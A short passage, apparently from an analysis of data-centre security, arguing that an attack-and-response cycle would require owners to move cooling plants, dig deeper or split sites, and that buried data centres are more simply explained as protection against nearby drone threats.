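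A cycle also requires owners to respond to the new weapon, for example by moving their cooling plants, digging deeper or splitting their sites again. Each side would then be reacting to the other's last move. Until that happens, the simpler explanation for a buried data centre is that its owner is protecting it from nearby drone threats.
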